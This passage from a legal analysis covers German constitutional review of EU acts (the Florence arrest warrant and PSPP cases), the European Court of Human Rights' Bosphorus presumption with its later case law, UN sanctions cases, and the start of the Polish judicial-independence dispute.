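Justice Landau dissented, arguing that a manifest breach should be enough for the court to intervene. He reasoned that all public power needs democratic legitimation, and that EU bodies have none when they go beyond the powers that national parliaments gave them. Pechstein, in *Zur Honeywell-Entscheidung des BVerfG vom 6.7.2010*, reported a worry that the court had reduced its reserved power to mere rhetoric. Möllers, in *Constitutional Ultra Vires Review of European Acts Only Under Exceptional Circumstances*, recalled that observers of the Lisbon judgment had wondered whether the court's threats would again be stronger than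 its actions. The court did not rule that an EU body had exceeded its powers for another ten years.

### The arrest warrant from Florence

The identity power first made a difference in an extradition case. In 1992, a Florence court had sentenced an American citizen in his absence to 30 years in prison for cocaine offences and taking part in a criminal organisation. Germany arrested him in 2014 under a European arrest warrant, which requires EU states to hand over wanted people and allows few grounds for refusal. He said he had known nothing of the trial, and that an Italian appeal court would normally decide from the old file without hearing new evidence. The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court allowed the extradition anyway, because new evidence was "in any case not impossible".

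His complaint would have failed under *Bananas*, since nobody suggested that the EU had generally stopped protecting rights. In its *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015*, the Federal Constitutional Court instead relied on Article 79(3), which covers human dignity, and promised to protect dignity "in every individual case", whatever the general standard of European law. The judges noted that serious violations could happen even in legal systems that usually protected rights effectively. Punishing people without establishing their personal guilt violates their dignity, and a court cannot properly establish guilt if the accused never gets to answer the charge.

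The judges withheld deference in this case even though the European court still met the general condition for it. They kept the exception narrow by requiring complainants to explain in detail how the decision they challenged violated their dignity. The remedy was also modest: if German authorities cannot ensure that the other state will respect the minimum rights of the accused, they must not extradite the person.

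The judges found no conflict with EU law, because the EU's own rules, properly interpreted, also required a full re-examination of the facts. The Düsseldorf court had therefore misapplied both those rules and the Basic Law. The Constitutional Court reversed its decision and left EU law untouched. Sarmiento (2016), in *Awakenings*, nevertheless saw the Constitutional Court firing "again", because it had applied its identity review for the first time to a case that EU law fully covered.

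Four months later, in *Aranyosi*, the EU Court held that states must postpone handing over anyone who faces a real risk of inhuman prison conditions. *Human Dignity, Identity Review of the European Arrest Warrant* (Hong, 2016) pairs the two rulings and describes the EU Court as a "listener" in a dialogue of courts. That may be right, but the lead case had reached the EU Court before the German order, and the sequence of rulings proves no more here than it did with *Nold*.

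### *PSPP*: what was wrong with *Weiss*

The court finally refused to follow an EU Court judgment in 2020, in a dispute about central banking. Five years earlier, the European Central Bank (ECB) had begun buying government bonds under a programme known as PSPP, to bring inflation up to its target of just under 2 per cent. The national central banks, including Germany's Bundesbank, eventually held more than €2 trillion of these bonds. Over 1,700 people complained to the Constitutional Court that the ECB was conducting economic policy and calling it monetary policy. The EU treaties leave economic policy largely to the member states.

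As *Honeywell* required, the German judges asked the EU Court first, and in *Weiss* (December 2018) that court upheld the programme. It classified the purchases as monetary policy because of their stated aim and instruments, and held that foreseeable effects on the wider economy did not change this. It gave the ECB broad discretion and found no "manifest error of assessment".

In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020*, the Federal Constitutional Court held by seven votes to one that this part of *Weiss* did not bind Germany. The dispute was about proportionality, the principle that a measure must suit its aim, go no further than necessary and not do more harm than the aim justifies. According to the German judges, the EU Court had accepted the ECB's account of its own aim without testing it and had not weighed benefits against harms. The EU Court had considered the risk of losses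 on the bonds, but not the effects on public debt, savings, pensions, property prices and companies that would otherwise have failed. Yet it looked at the real effects of measures in almost every other area of EU law, such as indirect discrimination and barriers to trade. In the judges' view, this let the ECB largely decide for itself how far its powers went.

The judges called the reasoning "simply not comprehensible" and therefore arbitrary. Since they did not consider themselves bound by *Weiss*, they examined the programme themselves and found that the ECB had not shown it had weighed these effects. They rejected the complainants' other main arguments. Despite serious concerns about how the EU Court had applied the ban on financing governments, they accepted its interpretation as tenable, and they found no threat to Germany's constitutional identity.

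It is doubtful that the error was obvious. The judges wrote that they had to respect an EU Court ruling even when there were weighty arguments against it. But they added that a breach may be "manifest" even if only a "careful and meticulously reasoned interpretation" reveals it, and even if other lawyers disagree. Finding such a breach is closer to redoing the addition in Raz's example of the long sum than to noticing a missing decimal. The judges also faulted the EU Court for asking only whether the ECB had made manifest errors, although they had promised to treat the EU Court with much the same restraint.

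Most commentators were unconvinced. Mayer, in *The Ultra Vires Ruling* (2020), remarked on the "sheer number" of mostly critical reactions within four months of the ruling. Verfassungsblog (2021) published the objection that the ruling undermined both the EU Court's authority and the uniform application of EU law.

### How the dispute ended

The judges let the bond purchases continue for the time being and told the German government and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to press the ECB for a proportionality assessment. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part after a transitional period of at most three months, unless the ECB adopted a new decision showing that the programme's economic effects were not out of proportion to its aims. Because the court had objected to missing reasons, the ECB could end the conflict by supplying them.

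The ECB set out its reasoning that summer, the government and the Bundestag accepted it, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. Some of the complainants asked the court to enforce its judgment, but it dismissed their applications in April 2021 (Federal Constitutional Court, *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution relating to the judgment*, 2021). Klamert's *The Weiss/PSPP story* (2021) notes that the judges found the applications inadmissible and in any case unfounded. According to Agence Europe's *German Constitutional Court rejects complaint against 'quantitative easing'* (2021), the judges relied on the detailed assessment that the government and the Bundestag had made of the ECB's later decisions.

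The European Commission, which can take member states to the EU Court for breaking EU law, still opened a case against Germany in June 2021 and closed it that December. EU Law Live's *PSPP* reports that Germany had given "very strong commitments", including formal recognition of the primacy of EU law. The government also promised to use every means it had to prevent another such ruling. But a government has few proper means of influencing an independent court, and the promise did not change the judges' power. The judges have since used that power cautiously. In December 2022 they rejected a challenge to the EU's borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund, finding no manifest breach.

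### Who cited the ruling

The Commission worried more about other countries' courts copying the judgment than about anything Germany might do. Brussels Report quotes the Commission's warning that the judgment set "a dangerous precedent", both for the German court and the highest courts of other member states. The worry had some basis. Within a week of the ruling, the Polish prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, told a German newspaper that it was one of the most important in the EU's history. His government was then fighting the EU Court over its changes to the Polish judiciary. In a speech to the European Parliament in October 2021, he defended the Polish Constitutional Tribunal's ruling against parts of the EU treaties and cited the German court among several others.

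The defenders reply by pointing to those other courts. In their 2015 order, the German judges listed decisions from ten countries, including Denmark, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, in which national courts put some limit on the primacy of EU law. The Czech Constitutional Court went further in 2012 and declared an EU Court judgment on pensions *ultra vires*. Polish politicians would therefore have had precedents to quote even without *PSPP*. In *PSPP*, the Federal Constitutional Court conceded that EU law could not work if any state could readily overrule it. But it argued that if states gave up reviewing EU acts completely, EU bodies would have sole control over the treaties, even when their interpretation amounted to an amendment.

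Another difference is that the German judges ruled against their own government and parliament, whereas Morawiecki was defending a ruling he had asked for. On this evidence, *PSPP* gave the Polish government a useful quotation but did not start its quarrel with the EU Court.

The critics are right, however, that the test applies only to the court that made the disputed ruling, not to the court that refuses to follow it. Any court can call a judgment incomprehensible, including one captured by a government that wants to escape supervision.

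### What is left of *Solange*

The Constitutional Court sits in two panels, called Senates. Six months before the Second Senate decided *PSPP*, the First Senate moved closer to the EU Court. A company director wanted Google to stop linking her name to the transcript of a 2010 television programme about the "dirty practices" of employers. EU data protection law fully governed the question, so German fundamental rights did not apply. In earlier cases of this kind, the Constitutional Court had left the protection of rights to the ordinary courts and the EU Court.

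In *Right to be forgotten II*, the Federal Constitutional Court (2019) instead reviewed the lower court's decision against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which it had never done before. It did so because individuals cannot complain directly to the EU Court that a national court has ignored their Charter rights. The judges accepted that the EU Court has the final say on what the Charter means, and promised to refer unresolved questions to it. The director lost because the judges found that the lower court had acceptably balanced her privacy against the broadcaster's freedom of expression.

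Under a companion ruling, *Right to be forgotten I* (2019), the Federal Constitutional Court applies German rights first where EU law leaves states some choice, and presumes that these also give the protection the Charter requires. This presumption is rebuttable and runs in the opposite direction to the one in *Solange II*, since it uses German standards in place of European ones.

Wendel (2020), in *The Two-Faced Guardian*, ranks the two rulings among the most important in the court's case law on rights. The more sceptical *Constitutional Status of Karlsruhe's Novel Jurisdiction in EU Fundamental Rights Matters* objects that they offer "consistency without finality". The German court can make other German courts read the Charter the same way, but only until the EU Court reads it differently.

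The *Solange* condition survives. The First Senate repeated that EU law takes precedence only if its protection of rights is sufficiently effective, and found that the Charter satisfies this. Mayer's point about continuity still holds, but the condition now affects fewer cases. A litigant who complains that German authorities misapplied EU law can now invoke the Charter in Karlsruhe, and one whose dignity is at stake can invoke constitutional identity. Only someone who challenges an EU rule itself on other grounds, as the mushroom and banana importers did, still has to prove a general decline in the EU's protection of rights.

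EU institutions could earn deference under *Solange*, as Lang, Kovács and Kumm noted. The drawback of the shift to identity and *ultra vires* review is that a good record does not protect them, because both kinds of review concern the act in dispute. In 2020 the German court held the EU Court's *Weiss* judgment *ultra vires*, even though the EU Court had a far stronger record on rights than in 1974.

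## Bosphorus: the European Court of Human Rights presumes equivalent protection

Under *Solange II*, a litigant in Germany could not win by showing that European protection of rights had failed in one case. The German court reviewed individual acts in other ways. The European Court of Human Rights uses one rule to test both the EU's system as a whole and the individual case. It presumes that the EU protects rights well enough, but an applicant can rebut this presumption by showing that protection obviously failed in their case.

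The Strasbourg court needed such a rule because the EU is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so nobody can bring a complaint against the EU there. But all EU member states are parties, and their officials carry out most EU law. Someone harmed by an EU rule can therefore complain only about the state that applied it, even if that state had no choice.

### The aircraft in Dublin

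The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bosphorus Hava Yolları Turizm ve Ticaret Anonim Şirketi v. Ireland* (2005). In April 1992 Bosphorus, a new Turkish charter airline, leased its only two aircraft, both Boeing 737s, from the Yugoslav national airline, JAT, for four years. It paid $1 million for each on delivery and agreed to a monthly rent of $150,000. A year later, during the wars that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia, the UN Security Council told states to impound any aircraft in which a person or company based in Serbia and Montenegro held "a majority or controlling interest". A European Community regulation made this law in every member state.

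One of the aircraft flew to Dublin for maintenance in May 1993. Bosphorus paid the $250,000 bill on 28 May, and the Irish authorities stopped the aircraft while it was waiting for clearance to take off. The UN sanctions committee considered leased aircraft to be covered by the sanctions. It later rejected a request to release the aircraft to Turkey, although the Turkish government promised to impound it there.

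Everyone in the Irish proceedings accepted that the lease was genuine and that JAT had no stake in Bosphorus. The High Court ruled for Bosphorus in June 1994, reading the regulation in light of its purpose. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the regulation covered a Yugoslav-owned aircraft that an innocent foreign company controlled. The EU Court said in July 1996 that it did, and the Supreme Court applied that answer in November, after the lease had expired. The UN had meanwhile suspended some of the sanctions, which allowed JAT to fly its own aircraft again. The suspension did not cover aircraft that states had already impounded, so the one leased to Bosphorus stayed in Dublin. Bosphorus lost about three of its four years with the aircraft and complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Ireland had violated its right to property.

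### How the judges built the presumption

The Strasbourg judges first found that Ireland had had no choice. The regulation applied directly in Irish law. The Supreme Court had to refer the disputed question to the EU Court, whose answer was binding and left only one possible outcome. The Supreme Court could not award compensation either, because the European rules did not allow any. Ireland had only complied with Community law, which the judges accepted as a legitimate aim "of considerable weight".

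The Court then had to reconcile two principles. The Convention does not stop states from transferring powers to an international organisation. But a state is responsible for everything its authorities do, whether domestic law or an international obligation required it (paragraph 153). If a transfer of powers ended this responsibility, governments could limit or exclude Convention rights at will (paragraph 154).

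The judges set out their compromise in paragraph 155. A state may do what an organisation's rules require "as long as" the organisation protects fundamental rights in a way at least equivalent to the Convention's. Both the rights themselves and the mechanisms for enforcing them must meet this standard. "Equivalent" means "comparable", because requiring identical protection could obstruct international cooperation. A finding of equivalence is never final, and the court can review it whenever the organisation's protection of rights changes.

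If the organisation passes this test, the court presumes that a state has respected the Convention when it "does no more than implement" its obligations as a member (paragraph 156). An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection of Convention rights was "manifestly deficient" in the particular case. The Convention's role as a "constitutional instrument of European public order" then outweighs the interest in cooperation. A state remains fully responsible for anything it does beyond its strict obligations (paragraph 157).

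The European Commission of Human Rights, which used to screen complaints for the court, had already relied on the idea of equivalent protection in a 1990 decision. *Bosphorus* added a full examination of the Community's record, in paragraphs 159 to 165. On the rights themselves, the judges relied on the EU Court's case law, as the German judges had in 1986. They could also cite later treaties that confirmed that case law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, although the Charter was not yet fully binding.

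Enforcement was the weaker part of the record, because individuals could rarely bring a case to the EU Court themselves. The Strasbourg judges admitted this but gave more weight to other routes. Member states and Community institutions could sue over breaches of Community law, which indirectly protected individuals. People could claim damages from the institutions. Above all, they could go to their national courts, which could refer questions to the EU Court, as the Irish Supreme Court had done. The judges concluded that Community protection was equivalent and had been so when Ireland impounded the aircraft.

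The judges surveyed procedures and legal principles, but did not ask how often people who complained to the EU Court about their rights had won, or how well the national courts used their power to refer questions. They then took only a few lines to decide whether the presumption had been rebutted. They considered the nature of the interference, the purpose of the sanctions and the EU Court's ruling, and saw "no dysfunction of the mechanisms of control". They therefore found no manifest deficiency, but did not say what one would look like.

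### Double standards

All 17 judges agreed that Ireland had not violated the Convention, but six rejected part of the reasoning. They objected to the majority's general, abstract review of the Community system because they thought the court could judge whether protection was equivalent only by looking at how it worked in specific cases, including how national courts used the EU Court's answers. They also thought the majority gave too little weight to the limits on individuals' access to the EU Court. Any person can complain to the Strasbourg court, and the six found it hard to accept that states could weaken this right by transferring powers to an organisation whose court most people have no access to.

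They worried most about double standards. The Strasbourg court normally asks whether a state has violated a right. Under the presumption, it asks only whether protection was manifestly deficient, which is an easier test for a state to pass. EU countries would therefore face lighter supervision than other parties to the Convention. Judge Ress, in a separate opinion, called the presumption unnecessary and potentially dangerous. He thought the court could still avoid a double standard if it kept examining each case, and wanted it to treat any departure by the EU Court from settled Strasbourg case law as a manifest deficiency.

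Norway is outside the EU but applies many of its market rules through the European Economic Area (EEA). According to *European Union law in the Court's case-law* (2025), a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the presumption does not in principle cover EEA law. A Norwegian authority and a Swedish one could therefore apply similar rules and face different standards in Strasbourg. The majority's best defence of this difference is that the EU and the EEA protect rights differently, and that the quality of supervision matters, not membership as such. That defence works only if the court checks the quality of supervision, so the six judges' complaint about abstract review is stronger than the complaint about unequal treatment.

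According to the registry's guide, the presumption has two purposes. It spares states from having to choose between breaking EU law and breaking the Convention, and it identifies when the court may supervise less intensively for the sake of international cooperation. Neither purpose requires anyone to believe that the EU always decides rights questions correctly.

### When the presumption applies

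The presumption arises only if two conditions are met, which the court stated in *Avotiņš v. Latvia* (2016). The national authorities must have had no discretion (the judges call it a "margin of manoeuvre"), and the full potential of the EU's own system for supervising fundamental rights must have been used. If either condition is not met, the applicant has no presumption to rebut.

The presumption applies only when a state has no discretion, because a state that can choose how to act can choose a way that respects the Convention, and so faces no dilemma. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), Belgium had sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece under the EU's rules on which country handles an asylum claim. Those rules also let any state handle a claim itself, so the judges did not apply the presumption. They reviewed the transfer in full and found that Belgium had violated the Convention.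 In *Povse v. Austria* (2013), by contrast, EU law obliged the Austrian courts to enforce an Italian order for a child's return without reviewing it, so the presumption applied and the complaint failed.

*Michaud v. France* (2012) shows why the EU's supervisory mechanisms also matter. EU directives against money laundering required lawyers to report suspicions about their clients in certain transactions. Patrick Michaud, a Paris lawyer, argued that the French rules implementing the directives violated lawyer-client confidentiality, which the Convention protects as part of private life. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected the challenge and refused to refer the confidentiality question to the EU Court, which had never ruled on it.

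The Strasbourg judges held that the presumption did not apply. It relies on the EU Court to check whether EU rules respect rights, and here nobody had given that court the chance to rule on the point. The Strasbourg judges therefore decided the case themselves. They still found no violation by France, because the duty to report did not cover a lawyer's work in defending clients and because reports went first to the head of the local bar.

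If every refusal to refer a question had the same effect, national courts would have to send the EU Court many pointless questions. In *Avotiņš* the Strasbourg court therefore said it would apply this condition "without excessive formalism". A national court need not refer a question if the case raises no genuine and serious question about fundamental rights, or if the EU Court has already explained how to interpret the rule consistently with those rights.

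*Recalibrating the ‘Strict Obligations’ Requirement of the Bosphorus Doctrine of Equivalent Protection* (Pergantis, 2024) describes *Avotiņš* as a turning point. The applicant owed money under a judgment that a Cypriot court had given in his absence. He told the Latvian courts that nobody had properly summoned him, but they enforced the judgment under an EU regulation on civil judgments. The regulation let a court refuse enforcement if the defendant had not received the documents in time, unless he had failed to use an available remedy in the country of origin. The Strasbourg court held that this left Latvia no discretion, since the rule determined the result once a court had established the facts. The applicant had also not asked for a reference to the EU Court of Justice or raised a specific argument that needed one, so the presumption applied.

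The Latvian Supreme Court had enforced the judgment without checking whether he could still have challenged it in Cyprus. The Strasbourg judges regretted this and said that such an automatic approach could in theory make protection manifestly deficient. But a remedy had been available and he had not used it, so the shortcoming did not harm him. A serious defect in a court's reasoning was therefore not enough to rebut the presumption when the outcome would probably have been the same.

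*Avotiņš* also gave national courts a duty. Many EU rules require them to trust decisions from other member states, and they must normally follow those rules. But if someone makes "a serious and substantiated complaint" of a manifest deficiency that EU law cannot remedy, the courts may not refuse to examine it merely because they are applying EU law.

### Two Romanians and the evidence about prisons

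The European Court of Human Rights first found the presumption rebutted five years later, in *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (2021). French courts had ordered two men surrendered to Romania under European arrest warrants. Both complained that this exposed them to inhuman or degrading treatment, which Article 3 of the Convention forbids. Codrut Moldovan won and Gregorian Bivolaru lost, largely because of the evidence each had presented to the French courts.

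A Romanian court had sentenced Moldovan to seven and a half years in prison for forcing six people, one of them a minor, to beg for him. When he came before the appeal court in Riom in June 2016, he cited four Strasbourg judgments from 2014 that had condemned conditions in Romanian prisons. The judges found reliable and up-to-date evidence of deficiencies and asked Romania for details of how it would hold him.

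Romania replied that Moldovan would spend 21 days in quarantine at Rahova prison in Bucharest and then probably go to Gherla prison. He would have two to three square metres of personal space, including the bed and other furniture. The reply also described the windows, washbasins and daily activities. Moldovan cited *Axinte*, another 2014 judgment, which dealt with Gherla among other prisons. In it, the Strasbourg court had found that a prisoner in severely overcrowded conditions had less than three square metres and sometimes less than two. The Riom judges approved Moldovan's surrender anyway, describing the offer as "at least 2-3 sq. m", which overstated it. France's Court of Cassation upheld their decision.

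In Strasbourg, the presumption applied. The EU Court had already laid down when a national court must refuse a surrender because of prison conditions, so the judges saw no need for a further reference. They also held that the Riom court had no independent discretion, because it had to assess the facts within the limits the EU Court had set. They then asked whether the Riom judges had had enough evidence in front of them to compel the conclusion that Moldovan faced a real risk, and found that they had:

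- The Strasbourg court's minimum for a shared cell is three square metres per person. Romania's own figures therefore gave rise to a strong presumption of a violation, and the Riom judges had not read those figures in the light of the earlier judgments about Gherla and Rahova.
- Romania's assurances about time outside the cell and other conditions, which might have made up for the lack of space, used stock phrases. The Riom judges had not weighed them when they assessed the risk.
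- Romania had not promised to keep him at Gherla. The Riom judges had said only that any other prison must offer conditions at least as good, although the evidence showed that many Romanian prisons fell short.

The judges concluded that protection had been manifestly deficient, found a violation of Article 3 and awarded Moldovan €5,000. They expressly declined to rule on whether Romania had respected the Convention, because they were reviewing only the French decision.

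This is close to a clear mistake in Raz's sense. A reader could see the main problem by comparing Romania's letter with the court's three-metre minimum, without repeating the French judges' whole assessment. The problem was also serious, because it concerned inhuman treatment. However, the judges needed some analysis to reject the assurances about other conditions, and the registry's guide describes their study of the case law and facts as "in-depth". So a deficiency can be manifest even if it takes work to establish, though this one took far less work than the German judges needed in *PSPP*.

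Bivolaru, the founder of a spiritual yoga movement, had fled Romania while facing criminal charges. Sweden's Supreme Court found in 2005 that he risked serious persecution for his beliefs, and Sweden gave him refugee status shortly before Romania joined the EU. In 2013 a Romanian court convicted him in his absence of sexual activity with a minor and sentenced him to six years in prison. French police arrested him in Paris in 2016, when he was carrying forged Bulgarian papers.

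He argued that his refugee status barred his surrender. He asked the Court of Cassation to refer a question that the EU Court in Luxembourg had never decided: what happens to an arrest warrant if one member state has recognised the wanted person as a refugee from a country that later joined the EU? The Court of Cassation refused. The Strasbourg judges considered the question genuine and serious, so, as in *Michaud*, the presumption did not apply to this part of the complaint. But after a full review they found no violation. The French courts had asked Sweden whether he was still a refugee. Sweden had replied that it did not plan to withdraw his status, but it had not said whether he was still in danger ten years on. The French courts had also examined his history in Romania and found no political purpose behind the warrant.

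The presumption did apply to Bivolaru's complaint about prison conditions, and he failed to rebut it. He had told the appeal court in Paris that torture "remained routine" in Romania and cited a report that mentioned beatings, but he gave no details about prison conditions. He did not rely on the EU Court's ruling about prisons until his case reached the Court of Cassation, which does not re-examine facts. The Strasbourg judges held that the French courts had no duty to ask Romania where or how it would detain him.

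The two men faced the same prison system in the same year, but only the one who produced specific evidence at the right stage could rebut the presumption. Conditions in the prisons did not depend on who produced that evidence. This is a drawback of putting the burden of proof on the person who wants an exception. The rule limits this drawback by requiring the government to dispel the doubt once an applicant has shown substantial grounds for fearing ill-treatment.

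### One rebuttal in two decades

The registry's guide confirms that Moldovan's was the first case in which the court found protection under EU law manifestly deficient. Julié and Fauvarque (2021), in *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France*, also point out that the court had never before held that carrying out a European arrest warrant violated Article 3. The guide, updated to the end of August 2025, names no second rebuttal, and neither does the court's *ECHR / EU* page up to late March 2026. Moldovan's is the only known successful rebuttal since 2005, though the page lists only selected new cases.

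| Case | What the state was carrying out | Did the presumption apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bosphorus* (2005) | Regulation on sanctions | Yes | Not rebutted |
| *M.S.S.* (2011), complaint against Belgium | Transfer of an asylum seeker | No, Belgium had discretion | Violation |
| *Michaud* (2012) | Directives on money laundering | No, the EU Court had not had the chance to rule | No violation |
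| *Povse* (2013) | Italian order to return a child | Yes | Not rebutted |
| *Avotiņš* (2016) | Cypriot civil judgment | Yes | Not rebutted |
| *Pirozzi* (2018) | Italian arrest warrant | Yes | Not rebutted |
| *Moldovan* (2021) | Romanian arrest warrant | Yes | Rebutted, violation |
| *Bivolaru* (2021), refugee status | Romanian arrest warrant | No, France's top court refused to refer a new question | No violation |
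| *Bivolaru* (2021), prison conditions | Romanian arrest warrant | Yes | Not rebutted |
| *Willems* (2021) | Regulation on biometric passports | Yes | Not rebutted |

A single success could mean that the EU protects rights well, that the test is too hard to meet, or that the court prefers to avoid the test by finding that the presumption does not apply. *M.S.S.* gives some support to the third explanation because it shows that applicants can win without rebutting the presumption.

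The Strasbourg court also did not contradict the EU Court in the one case where it found the presumption rebutted. The EU Court's case law already required French judges to refuse a surrender that would expose someone to inhuman treatment, but they misjudged the evidence. In *Bosphorus* and *Povse*, where the EU Court had answered a question in the same dispute, the presumption was not rebutted. The Strasbourg court has not yet found an EU Court ruling itself manifestly deficient.

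Pergantis thinks that *Moldovan* should not have been a *Bosphorus* case at all. A court that can weigh evidence about prisons and refuse to surrender someone has discretion. And if EU law obliged France to refuse, then France broke EU law by surrendering Moldovan, so a presumption meant for states that comply with EU law should not have applied. The Strasbourg judges answered, correctly, that EU law determines what must follow from the facts, but the French judges erred in assessing the facts, which EU law left to them. Pergantis also notes the odd result that France lost on the point where the presumption applied and won on the point where it did not.

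### UN sanctions and the missing court

Bosphorus lost its case, but the EU Court heard its arguments. People the UN itself puts on a sanctions list have often had no court to hear theirs. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden's network. The EU then froze his assets by regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence, and he could not challenge the listing before any UN court. The committee could reconsider the listing, but its members were diplomats who decided by consensus and did not have to give him reasons.

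Kadi sued in the EU courts. The lower court ruled in 2005 that it could hardly review a measure that simply carried out a Security Council decision. On appeal, the European Commission proposed a condition much like the one in *Solange*, under which the EU Court should not intervene so long as listed people had an acceptable opportunity to be heard within the UN system. The EU Court rejected this in *Kadi* (2008), holding that the committee's procedure did not offer the guarantees of judicial protection and that EU measures must respect fundamental rights whatever their origin. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because the EU had violated his rights to a hearing, to effective judicial review and to property. The judges left the UN listing itself in place, and kept the freeze in effect for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

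The EU Court treated the UN much as the German court had treated the Community in 1974, and the pressure seems to have had some effect. In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list, and the committee removed Kadi in 2012 after such a request. But an ombudsperson is not a court, and the office did not cover most other UN sanctions.

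*Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) arose from one of the regimes outside its remit. In 2003 the Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of senior members of Saddam Hussein's former government and transfer those assets to a development fund for Iraq. A UN committee listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi, who had allegedly managed money for the Iraqi secret services, along with a company he ran. When Switzerland moved to confiscate their assets, the Swiss courts checked that the names were on the list but refused to examine whether they belonged there.

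A chamber of the Strasbourg court applied the *Bosphorus* test in 2013. It found that the UN did not give listed people equivalent protection, so Switzerland could not rely on the presumption. The Grand Chamber also found a violation of the right to a court, but for a different reason. The Security Council had not expressly forbidden national courts to review listings, so the judges read its resolution as allowing those courts to check that a listing was not arbitrary. Switzerland had therefore faced no conflict between its UN and Convention obligations, and the judges saw no need to decide whether UN protection was equivalent.

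That reading avoided a confrontation with the Security Council but left national courts unsure what to do if a resolution did forbid review. Even so, neither European court would defer to a body merely because it had authority and an important purpose. Both insisted that someone independent must be able to examine the complaint, as judges in Dublin and Luxembourg had done in *Bosphorus*.

### Adjusting or abandoning the doctrine

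Pergantis's broader criticism concerns mutual trust, the EU principle that member states must normally presume that the others respect fundamental rights. When this principle stops a national court from checking a decision from another member state, the state has no discretion, so the Strasbourg court applies its own presumption and checks less too. The applicant then faces two presumptions, and perhaps no court reviews the complaint in full. According to Pergantis, the Strasbourg judges noticed this unfairness and began to interpret the no-discretion condition loosely to correct it. They applied the presumption in cases such as *Avotiņš* and *Moldovan*, where national courts had some power of review, but not in some child abduction cases where those courts had little or none.

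Pergantis wants the court to look at equivalence instead. If EU rules oblige a national court to trust another country blindly, the EU's protection of rights is incomplete, because national courts are supposed to be part of it. The Strasbourg court could then find that protection in that field is not equivalent and review the case in full. This would address the concern of the six judges of 2005, who wanted the court to test equivalence against how the system works in practice. It would also make deference less predictable for states, which would have to wait for Strasbourg to assess each field of EU law.

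In *Post-EU Accession to the ECHR*, Imamović argues that the court should give up the doctrine. Imamović examined the case law from 2005 to 2021 and found that the court lacks a clear method for using the presumption. *M.S.S.* and *Moldovan* support this complaint, because the court treated them differently even though EU law let a national court refuse to send someone abroad in both cases. Abandoning the presumption might change fewer results than it seems. The court already gives states wide latitude on matters such as property, and the judges who disliked the presumption in *Bosphorus* still thought that Ireland should win. But states would lose some certainty, because they could no longer assume that obeying EU law would normally satisfy the Convention.

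Both critics tie their proposals to the EU's accession to the Convention, which would remove the original reason for the presumption by letting people complain about the EU itself. Under the draft agreement, the EU and a member state could answer a complaint together as "co-respondents". *EU Accession to the ECHR* notes that the agreement also provides for the prior involvement of the EU Court. If the EU Court had not yet examined the point, it could rule before Strasbourg does, which would address the concern behind *Michaud*. Pergantis argues that the EU should then face the same review as every other party, and sees accession as the only real solution.

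The EU has had a legal duty to join the European Convention on Human Rights since 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect, but in December 2014 its highest court, the EU Court, stopped the first attempt by declaring a draft agreement incompatible with the EU treaties. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights counts 11 issues that the EU Court wanted the negotiators to resolve. One was mutual trust, because the EU Court feared that Strasbourg would require member states to check on one another. Negotiators reached a revised draft in 2023, and Glas (2025) reports in *Friendly Settlements and Unilateral Declarations in Cases Involving EU law* that it addresses all but one of the issues. The remaining, difficult issue concerns foreign and security policy. *Between lights and shadows* explains that the treaties keep many EU acts in this area outside the EU Court's jurisdiction. Accession could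 therefore let Strasbourg judges review acts that the EU's own judges cannot.

In November 2025 the Commission asked the EU Court for an opinion on the new draft. FRA describes this opinion as the last step before ratification can start. The EU Court, whose record the Strasbourg judges have presumed to be adequate since 2005, must therefore decide whether the EU may submit to their full review.

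## Polish courts: what happens when a court's independence is in doubt

The German and Strasbourg judges sometimes thought the EU Court of Justice had reasoned badly or gone too far, but they never doubted its independence. After the national-conservative party Law and Justice (PiS) took power in Poland in 2015, European judges began to doubt the independence of Polish courts. They had to decide how far to trust ordinary criminal courts, whose judges worked under growing political pressure, and whether the Constitutional Tribunal was still a court.

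### The suspect in Ireland

On 5 May 2017 Irish police arrested Artur Celmer under three European arrest warrants. Polish courts had issued them in 2012 and 2013 to try him for offences including drug trafficking. Celmer argued that he could no longer get a fair trial in Poland. The Irish High Court found strong support for this in a December 2017 document in which the European Commission proposed that the member states declare a clear risk of a serious breach of the rule of law in Poland.

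The High Court judge pointed to several changes in Poland. The justice minister had also become the public prosecutor and could discipline the presidents of courts. Supreme Court judges faced compulsory retirement. Political appointees would largely dominate the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates for judges' posts. The government had also made invalid appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal and refused to publish some of its judgments. The judge concluded that Poland had breached the rule of law, and asked the EU Court whether a court still had to examine what would happen to Celmer in particular.

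The answer came in July 2018 in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Minister for Justice and Equality (Deficiencies in the System of Justice)* (2018), usually called *LM* after the initials that the court gave Celmer. Mutual trust normally prevents EU states from checking whether another state respected fundamental rights in a specific case. But this trust depends on the independence of the courts that issue the warrants and try the suspects. When a suspect disputes their independence, the court deciding on surrender has to answer two questions in order:

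- *The systemic question.* Is there a real risk of unfair trials in that country because of systemic or generalised deficiencies in the independence of its courts? The evidence must be "objective, reliable, specific and properly updated", and a recent Commission proposal like the one on Poland is particularly relevant. Independent judges take no instructions from anyone and keep an equal distance from the parties. The rules on appointing, dismissing and disciplining them must leave no reasonable doubt about this.
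- *The individual question.* Are there substantial grounds for believing that this person will run that risk? The court must find out whether the deficiencies affect the courts that would handle the case. It then considers the suspect's personal situation, the alleged offence and the facts behind the warrant. It must ask the court that issued the warrant for any further information it needs, and must refuse surrender if the replies do not dispel a real risk.

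The Irish judge had to answer the individual question, however bad the system looked, unless the EU suspended the arrest-warrant system for Poland. The Council of ministers could do that only after the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, found unanimously that Poland was in serious and persistent breach of the EU's values. Hungary's government had said it would veto such a finding, so in practice the suspension could not happen.

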